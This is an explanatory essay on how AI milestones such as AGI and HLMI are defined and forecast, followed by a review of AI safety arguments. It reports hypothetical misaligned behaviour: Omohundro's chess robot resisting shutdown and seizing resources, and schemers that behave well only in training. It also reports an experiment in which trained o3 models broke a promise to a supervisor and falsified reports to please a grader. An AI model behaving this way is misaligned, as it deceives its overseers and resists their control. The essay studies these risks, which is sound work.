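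### Four terms and a hard case for each

There is no agreement on how much of the range of human intellectual work an *AGI* must cover, so it is unclear whether the term applies to systems with uneven abilities. For example, an AI might do most of a lawyer's work, and draft contracts better than most lawyers, but be unable to remember a client after a conversation ends, as any trainee could.

*HLMI* is a stricter standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. The definition excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and it concerns feasibility, not adoption. Because it covers every other task, HLMI would not have arrived if machines outdid people at science, law and management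 but a human electrician could still wire a house for less.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't mention what the AI can do, so a program that only designed cheap fusion reactors might qualify, while a machine that could do every job would not if governments kept it switched off. The change may also be hard to recognise while it is happening, and historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution began.

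A *superintelligence* must greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain, and it is hard to judge whether a mind that is merely fast does so. Suppose the faithful copy of Ana ran a thousand times faster than a brain. If performance means how much work someone finishes by Friday, the copy would far outdo anyone alive at whatever Ana could learn to do, but if it means the hardest problem someone can solve with unlimited time, the copy would perform exactly as well as Ana.

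AGI, HLMI and superintelligence are defined by ability, transformative AI by its effect on the world, and terms such as "language model" by mechanism. An engineer can say at once whether a program is a language model, but testers may need months to find out what it can do. People usually want to know about its effect, but economists might need years to establish whether it has transformed the economy.

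AI's ability is an uncertain guide to its effect, so a person can expect very capable AI soon without expecting transformative AI soon. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups, including academic economists, employees of AI companies and the general public, about AI and the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in ability by 2030, but also expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only slightly faster than the 2.0% that official and private forecasters usually predict for the medium run.

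### Two milestones 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues' autumn 2023 survey shows how much a definition can matter. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, asking 1,714 about HLMI and another 774 about the *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Each researcher matched three years with three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's answers, which gives the probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and averaged the curves:

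F(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

People usually quote the year in which F reaches one half. They often call it the median forecast, but it comes from the averaged curve and may differ from the median researcher's answer.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so for any year t

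P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The forecasts have this the wrong way round, by ten years at the 10% mark and by 69 years at the 50% mark.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought of manual work only when the question mentioned "occupations", or have answered about adoption despite the instructions. So we can't attribute the whole 69-year gap to the definition. But a pension planner who saw only one of the two dates would be off by decades if the other was right.

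Even with a fixed definition, the wording of the question made a large difference. Researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range, from a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary of what researchers believed, though it combines two questions that they plainly treated as different.

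These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics within 27 years. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture.

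"HLMI" has also become ambiguous, because surveys define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* requires them to beat humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work such as an electrician's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses the 69-year gap but misquotes the definition behind it, describing HLMI as machines that can do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Anyone relying on the review would think that researchers' 2047 forecast was for a much easier milestone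 than the one they considered.

The newest comparable survey is about AGI instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

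| Survey | Milestone | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Full automation of labor | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
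| AI Futures Project, 2025 | HLMI | Every cognitive task, better than people | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | Nearly all desk work, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Different people answered these surveys in different years, so the definitions explain only part of the spread. The AI Futures Project's respondents, for example, chose to take part in a forecasting exercise about AI.

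The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. For someone who held both views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so this person would think it more likely than not that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never. The institute's article also has a footnote with a different definition, under which AI must outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best lawyer in the world is much harder than beating nine lawyers out of ten.

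### Attempts to repair "AGI"

"AGI" was supposed to be more precise than "AI", but by 2024 Seth Herd was asking LessWrong readers for a better term because "AGI" had become too vague. It had also become ambiguous. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) points out that OpenAI alone has used two definitions: autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and systems "generally smarter than humans". The first definition depends on what people pay for. If wages for nurses and carers doubled, care would make up a larger share of economically valuable work, and an unchanged machine that was bad at care might no longer count as AGI.

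Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should give up AGI as the field's main goal. One of the six traps they describe is the "Illusion of Consensus", in which a shared term hides disagreement about what people are trying to build. They find eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn new ones, and its performance on unseen data. They also argue that defining AGI by economic value involves a political choice that users of the definition seldom defend. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead, and deliberately offer no definition of AGI themselves.

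A survey result fits the first of these points. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% "A lot", although their forecasts varied widely. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice is sensible for a laboratory choosing its next project, but it helps forecasters less, because breadth may be what worries a government. For example, a clerk whose job disappears can retrain for another, unless the same machine can do that job too.

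Others have tried to keep the term AGI and make it more exact. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels. An "emerging" AGI does a wide range of tasks at least as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A system at the top level outperforms everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit the paper with avoiding the Illusion of Consensus, since it calls for people to examine their disagreements. The levels deal well with the vagueness, but testers need a list of tasks before they can assign a system to one, and the paper left that list open.

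Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supplied a list. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They then take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on about a century of test results. Each ability aₖ is worth up to 10 percentage points:

AGI score = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀

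A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

The total score doesn't show that zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights give a system credit for speed even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. A system with full marks on everything else would score 90% and look nearly finished. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call it AGI, so the objection doesn't refute their definition, but the score is a poor measure of how far a system is from AGI. The definition gives no reason to add the ten marks rather than multiply them, and multiplying would have given GPT-5 a score of zero.

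The list also leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also doesn't state whether a system may wait for prompts or has to act on its own. Two forecasters could accept all ten tests and still disagree about whether a machine that only answers questions would pass.

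### ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests and competitions, define AGI by learning instead of by a list of abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a system's capacity to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Their test consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. Each turn, it presses one of a few keys or selects a square. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers, so random trial and error scores poorly. Human testers could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

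But by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

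The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories to fit in the context window. OpenAI had already found in July that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

There is a good case for each setup. The human testers could remember their thinking from a moment earlier, so taking this ability away from a model makes the comparison unfair. But a setup that one company's models need makes it harder to compare them with other companies' models. Memory can also come from outside the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run on an open model and a single graphics processor. They write the rules they have confirmed into files and consult them later.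 These agents scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC Prize competition. The score reflects the model and its files together, just as the sepsis results depended on whether one agent or a team did the work.

OpenAI treated the result as a milestone. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the test saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to separate good systems from better ones. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed it had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

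ARC Prize, which built the test, disagreed, writing of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence, and confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors and a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that success on the test didn't prove Astra was AGI. He expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

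The critics are right that the test didn't settle the matter. Astra learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, which is strong evidence of one ability that earlier models lacked. It is much weaker evidence that Astra can acquire "any skill a human can", because moving coloured squares doesn't test skills such as calming an angry customer. The foundation doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI either. It describes the gap between AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target" and makes harder tests as models improve. The definition has stayed the same, but harder tests are needed because a test can't measure improvement beyond its top score.

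Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends on the definition. It hasn't by Grace and colleagues' standard for HLMI, because Astra can't wire a house. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on how much valuable work Astra can do unsupervised, which a puzzle game can't establish. The experts who expected AGI around 2050 were forecasting a machine that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. Someone who heard Brockman in September and concluded that those experts were wrong by 24 years would be equivocating, because Brockman was talking about something else.

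### Exact rules for a loose concept

Forecasters can reply that they need only a *resolution rule*, a procedure that will eventually give a yes or a no, and not a settled concept. For example, a forecast of at least one millimetre in the airport's rain gauge is exact even though "rain" is vague, so nobody has to decide whether a heavy mist counts.

The same approach works for AI. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when somebody will announce the first general AI system, which must, among other things, be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Because the conditions are public, people who dislike them as a definition of general AI can still learn from the change.

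Good rules for settling forecasts are hard to write. In November 2026, even the precise statement "An AI scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3" was true on one setup and false on the other. The Forecasting Research Institute handles such cases with a vote, in which the answer is yes if more than half of its panel agrees that AGI exists. This always gives a result, but it means the experts are forecasting their colleagues' opinions. In an earlier report, the institute presented answers of this kind as ordinary probabilities, and corrected the wording after a critic objected. The experts had estimated that 23% of the panel would say AI was closest to a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, which is different from estimating a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to think otherwise.

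Exact questions can also leave the main disagreement unresolved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had forecast AI's progress in 2025 about equally well. Some of those who expect HLMI later expect no slower progress on the tests, but they think the tests are weaker evidence of how close HLMI is, so another year of accurate scores won't change their minds.

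This limits what a resolution rule can do, but a question about "AGI" still needs one, since nobody can check a forecast whose meaning the forecaster can revise afterwards. It is often better to drop the term and ask about whatever the user needs to know. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave AI an even chance of being able, by 2030, to handle software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record of past predictions, said 2028. A software company can plan its hiring around that without deciding what general intelligence is. A finance ministry would do better to ask about employment and growth, as Tetlock and colleagues did, because a very capable machine that few firms use won't change tax revenue much.

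## Which safety arguments carry over from one kind of mind to another

Forecasters can often avoid the word "AI" by asking about particular tasks. People who worry about losing control of very capable machines can't be so specific, because nobody has built those machines yet. They have to argue from broader categories, such as all systems that pursue goals or all systems produced by a certain kind of training. This is fine if the premises are true of every mind they apply the argument to, but they have to check that.

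Eliezer Yudkowsky expects few general claims to carry over from one AI design to another, since two designs may differ more than a person and a petunia. According to Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, the answer to most questions about what AIs will do may depend on the exact design, because AIs are not like a foreign tribe with shared customs.

Yet Yudkowsky also makes a sweeping prediction about AI. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, he and Nate Soares hold that present training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The reply objects that they offer no evidence. Yudkowsky's warning is still compatible with his prediction if very different minds would have the same reasons to do certain things.

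### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that safety arguments would carry over from one kind of AI to another. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous, because sufficiently advanced AI "of any design" will have certain *drives*, meaning tendencies that are present unless designers deliberately counteract them.

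The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes what such a robot would do. If people unplug the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers and money would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and rob banks. It would resist an engineer who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. It would improve its own software, and it might put copies of itself in several places in case somebody destroyed one.

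The argument needs four premises:

1. The system acts to bring about some state of the world.
2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including effects on itself.
3. It chooses roughly as a rational agent would.
4. Nothing in its goals counts against the harm it would do.

Economists give the third premise an exact meaning. For each possible action a, a rational agent works out the expected utility

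EU(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · U(s)

where U(s) is how much it values the outcome s and P(s | a) is the chance of s if it does a. It then takes the action with the highest total. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains why an advanced machine would come to behave like this. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and other people can make money out of you. Competition removes such habits once somebody exploits them, but a machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them in advance.

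A spam filter doesn't meet the first two premises, since it can only sort messages. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) applies the same reasoning to chess programs. An ordinary chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches, so more computing power will produce better moves but never a plan to prevent itself from being unplugged. This is a good argument against fearing chess software, but it doesn't apply to a language model agent, whose possible actions include running programs and sending emails.

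The self-replicating factory fails the second premise, because it follows a fixed program and makes no predictions. A corporation roughly satisfies the first three, and how far it satisfies the fourth depends on the people in it. The faithful copy of Ana, the retired teacher, clearly fails the fourth, because Ana cares about many things besides any one project.

Omohundro says the chess robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", and cites estimates that sociopaths make up 4% of people and 20% of prisoners. He proposes building machines with cooperative goals and setting up laws and enforcement for them like those that usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm. "AI" is the wrong category for this argument, because most of today's AI systems fail at least one of its four premises and a single-minded human could satisfy them all.

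*AI prediction case study 5* separates two claims in Omohundro's work: that an AI design could end up with the drives he describes, and that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the first, weaker claim. The second depends on what goals real machines will have.

### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a system too unintelligent to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent one that strongly wants to be stupid and soon makes itself so.

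The orthogonality thesis applies to every candidate mind, but only because it implies so little about any of them. It rules out the assumption that a more intelligent ape must be a kinder one, but it can't be used to predict what the ape will want. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe, but this is still a claim about what could exist.

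With his other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom predicts that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as resources, better technology and survival, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. This is close to Omohundro's argument, but Bostrom adds qualifications that depend on the kind of mind.

The argument that an intelligent agent will try to preserve itself applies more strongly to some minds than to others. A program that can copy itself exactly need not care whether any particular copy keeps running, as long as something with the same goals survives. An uplifted ape has only one body, so it has more reason to resist anyone who tries to kill it.

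Whether an agent would keep acquiring resources also depends on its circumstances. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to gather them almost without limit, because it could colonise space by launching one self-replicating probe. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to check again and again that it had made exactly 32. But all existing minds either lack easy ways to get resources or face rivals as strong as themselves, and an agent in that position might find that expansion wasn't worth the effort.

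Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of the instrumental convergence thesis prove much less than they need to. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it, or pursue it without going as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

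A simple inequality makes the gap visible. Let g be the amount by which seizing power would advance an agent's main goal, h the harm to others, w the weight that the agent gives to this harm, and c the cost of trying, including the risk of punishment. A rational agent seizes power only if

g > w·h + c

Instrumental convergence is a reason to think g is usually above zero. The chess robot is dangerous because its w is zero, so any gain greater than the cost is enough. Omohundro's cooperative goals would raise w, and the laws would raise c. A real mind's w depends on where its values came from, and neither of Bostrom's theses is about that.

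Thorstad thinks language models have a decent grasp of human values. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes one, but not that it would never pursue one. Thorstad's objection to evidence from very simple systems is stronger. One program learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its behaviour is weak evidence about a model that can explain why this would be a mistake.

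Other philosophers have asked what follows when we know nothing about an agent's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models this ignorance with a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but has a randomly generated utility function. A goal is convergent if such an agent would probably choose the options that serve it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

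These results are most useful when we know nothing about a mind's origin, but we know something about the origin of each mind discussed here. Evolution gave the ape its desires, Ana's copy would have Ana's desires, and a language model's tendencies come from text and training. A forecaster who treated any of them as a random agent would ignore the best evidence available.

### From possible minds to the ones people build

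Most of the minds that could exist would be nothing like ours, and it is tempting to infer that the ones we build will probably be alien too. This is a *counting argument*: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a special reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. If p(m) is the probability that builders end up with the mind m, then

P(alien) = Σ p(m), summed over all the alien minds m

The chance that a newly built mind is alien equals the proportion of possible minds that are alien if every mind is equally likely to be built. But builders don't choose at random, and they can't build most possible minds. A commenter on MinibearRex's *The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012) pointed out that a few tens of thousands of researchers can produce only a small set of AIs in the near future, though these might be spread over a large region of the design space.

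A small region of possible minds may also be unsafe. Another commenter thought that someone aiming for a friendly AI might, through a tiny error, produce a machine that tortures simulated people. If so, the minds to worry about are close to the target, and the vast number of strange minds elsewhere is irrelevant.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the best-known criticism of counting arguments. It responds to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith reasoned that a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas an AI that behaves well for the right reasons needs a fairly specific one. By this reasoning, there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

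Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about addition. There are 10,000² = 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers once trained a neural network on only 992 of these problems. The number of ways to answer the rest is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

and nearly all of these are wrong almost everywhere. If training chose among them at random, the network would get an unseen problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. In reality networks do learn to add. Bad solutions certainly exist, because other researchers produced some by rewarding networks for failing on unseen data, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

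Some commenters replied that the parody refutes only counts that treat all solutions as equally likely. Training favours simple solutions, and the rule for addition is far simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so a count that gives simple solutions more weight correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. The same weighting may not favour helpful AIs, because helpfulness is a complicated goal and many other goals are simpler.

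A more important difference between the parody and the original is that a network that has only memorised its training problems fails on new sums, while a successful schemer passes every test, whatever its goal. The fact that networks can add is therefore weak evidence that they don't scheme. Scheming takes extra planning, which may make it less likely, but finding out requires studying how training works. The figure of 0.1% is far too confident.

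Researchers trained a program to fetch a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the program learned to fetch it. Both the fault and the fix came from the training data, and nobody could have predicted either by counting possible goals. However, the researchers could fix the fault only because somebody had noticed that running to the right might not always lead to the coin.

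The share of minds that are friendly depends on whether we count goals, programs or settings of a network. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) traces this difficulty to Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle about probability. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle, and the puzzle is how likely a random chord is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. The answers differ because "random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to draw the chord.

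A commenter objected that friendly minds would be rare on almost any way of counting minds, unless somebody built a lot of specific information into the count. The reply was that only a tiny fraction of the DNA that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet it turned out to be fairly easy for a selection process to favour legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours leaving humans alone just as reliably.

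Both sides have a point, and they disagree less about particular minds. An upload has specific information, because copying a person's brain also copies whatever made that person fond of children. Language models get some from the human text they learn from, though nobody knows how much of it shapes their behaviour. A program whose bits were chosen by coin toss would have none, so the counting argument is strongest against programs of that kind, which nobody is trying to build.

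### Alignment between any two agents

*Reason About Intelligence, Not AI* describes alignment as agreement in values between any two agents, not just between a human and a machine. Nearly all the evidence about how such agreement succeeds or fails comes from people, animals and organisations, and the post criticises researchers for neglecting it.

One of the post's examples about lying is a proof of a theorem, which you check the same way whether it comes from a language model or a person, so this safeguard carries over completely. In another, a model says it dislikes the taste of coffee. You know it has never tasted any, whereas a person could easily deceive you. One commenter doubted that the model's claim must be a lie, and asked whether a blind person can't have a favourite colour. Either way, we judge the claim partly by what we know about the speaker, including what kind of mind it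 has.

Another commenter suggested replacing the post's example of corporations with a comparison between humans and animals, where the difference in intelligence is undeniable. This comparison also has a weakness, because people shaped the values of a less intelligent species when they bred wolves into dogs that suit them. With a superintelligence, they would have to shape the values of something more intelligent than themselves.

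A third commenter argued that corporations strengthen the warning, because their human values ought to make them much easier to align than a superintelligent AI, and yet our record with them is poor. Corporations may not be easier to align in every respect, though. Engineers can put the same AI through the same dilemma a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which a regulator can't do with a bank.

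The post's call for a separate justification on each topic is reasonable, because some safety arguments carry over between kinds of mind and others don't. Anyone who inspects a clever agent has to allow for the possibility that it behaves well only while being watched, whether the agent is a restaurant cook or a language model. But locking the door, which might contain an ape, would be useless against a program that had already copied itself elsewhere.

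### Would minds like ours be safer?

If alignment depends on where values come from, one strategy is to start with a mind that already has human values. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that this would solve the alignment problem by avoiding it. The essay counts a mind as "biological" if it is organised much like a human brain, even if it isn't made of living tissue. Such minds include uploads, rougher computer simulations of brains, people with brain implants, and brains enlarged by genetic engineering.

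The case for predicting a mind's motives from human ones is strongest for a faithful upload, meaning an accurate digital copy of a particular person's mind. Bostrom lists inheritance from a human being as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. An upload's makers could also look at how the original person treated people for decades before being copied, which is evidence no other AI developer has.

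Bostrom warns, however, that the copy's values could easily become corrupted during uploading, or later as people enhanced it. And human values are no guarantee of safety, since every tyrant in history has had a human brain. If a company uploaded 100 people at random, and Omohundro's figure of 4% is about right, the chance of including at least one sociopath would be

1 − 0.96^100 ≈ 0.98

Careful selection would lower this, but a mistake would be costly, because the company could copy that person a million times.

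Much less of the safety argument carries over to the rougher simulations. They would reproduce the general layout of a brain without copying any particular person, so they would have nobody's kindness to inherit. An enlarged human brain would at least develop in a child, whom somebody would have to raise. An uplifted ape would also have a brain much like ours, but it wouldn't be human. Wild chimpanzees sometimes band together to kill their neighbours, and a more intelligent chimpanzee might do so more effectively.

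The essay's critics mostly doubted the timing. One thought neither uploading nor advanced implants would arrive before AGI, and that genetic engineering would probably be too slow as well as illegal. The essay's argument depends on biological superintelligence coming first, which looks unlikely when mapping one human brain would still cost trillions of dollars at recent prices. Another commenter joked that the idea reminded them of Doctor Octopus, the *Spider-Man* villain whose mechanical arms take control of him. Connecting a decent person to a powerful AI indeed doesn't ensure that the person stays in charge.

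### A finding about language models in training

Broad arguments leave open how real systems behave, while findings from experiments on particular systems may not apply to others. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI published a study of *reward-seeking*. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's work. A reward-seeking model does whatever it expects the grader to reward, even if its developers or users want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, describes a case in which a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

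Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's criteria from the developers' wishes by training two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. The first copy's documents, thousands of memos, articles and other texts, described a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers trained the models on these claims instead of putting them in the prompt, where a model might recognise them as a test.

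Both copies promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then faced a programming task that they could finish only by using it. The team ran this experiment with an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the texts said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
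| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader rewards. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. The late version's written reasoning often made the choice explicit, so it could describe the conflict and still break its word. This is also a reason for caution about Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o.

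The result covers a much smaller class than "AI". It comes from one training run of one family of models, before any safety training, on mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues say their claims hold only for the kinds of task they tested. They also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on tests. In a choice between two styles of code, that training raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other, Kimi K2.5. The effect had the same direction in both models but not the same size, even though they are systems of the same general kind.

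A spam filter can't be a reward-seeker in this sense, because it has no representation of a grader. A faithful upload of Ana could have one, since Ana knows what an examiner is. But no grader shaped her character over millions of scored attempts. An upload that engineers had repeatedly rewarded for obedience would be much closer to the o3 case.

The uplifted ape would get its intelligence from altered genes, but it would learn its habits from its upbringing. Its keepers might well teach it to please whoever feeds it, as many dog owners accidentally teach their dogs. This suggests the hypothesis that rewarding apparent good behaviour can teach any learner to care about appearances. The 87% figure does not help predict how often the ape would cheat. Nor could anyone repeat the experiment on the ape, because the method requires two otherwise identical subjects with opposite beliefs.

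### Six systems and five claims

The table gives the author's assessment of how far five common claims about AI hold for six systems.

| Author's assessment | Can people copy it exactly? | Is it much faster than a person? | Do its values come from humans? | Does it seek resources? | Does it have moral claims on us? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes, at one task | It has no values | No | No |
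| Language model agent | Yes | Yes, at many tasks | In part, through text and training | Sometimes, as a means to a task | Disputed |
| Faithful upload | Yes | Perhaps, given enough computing power | Yes | About as much as the original person | Strong, if it is conscious |
| Uplifted ape | No | No | A few, through upbringing | Yes, as other apes do | Strong, even before the uplift |
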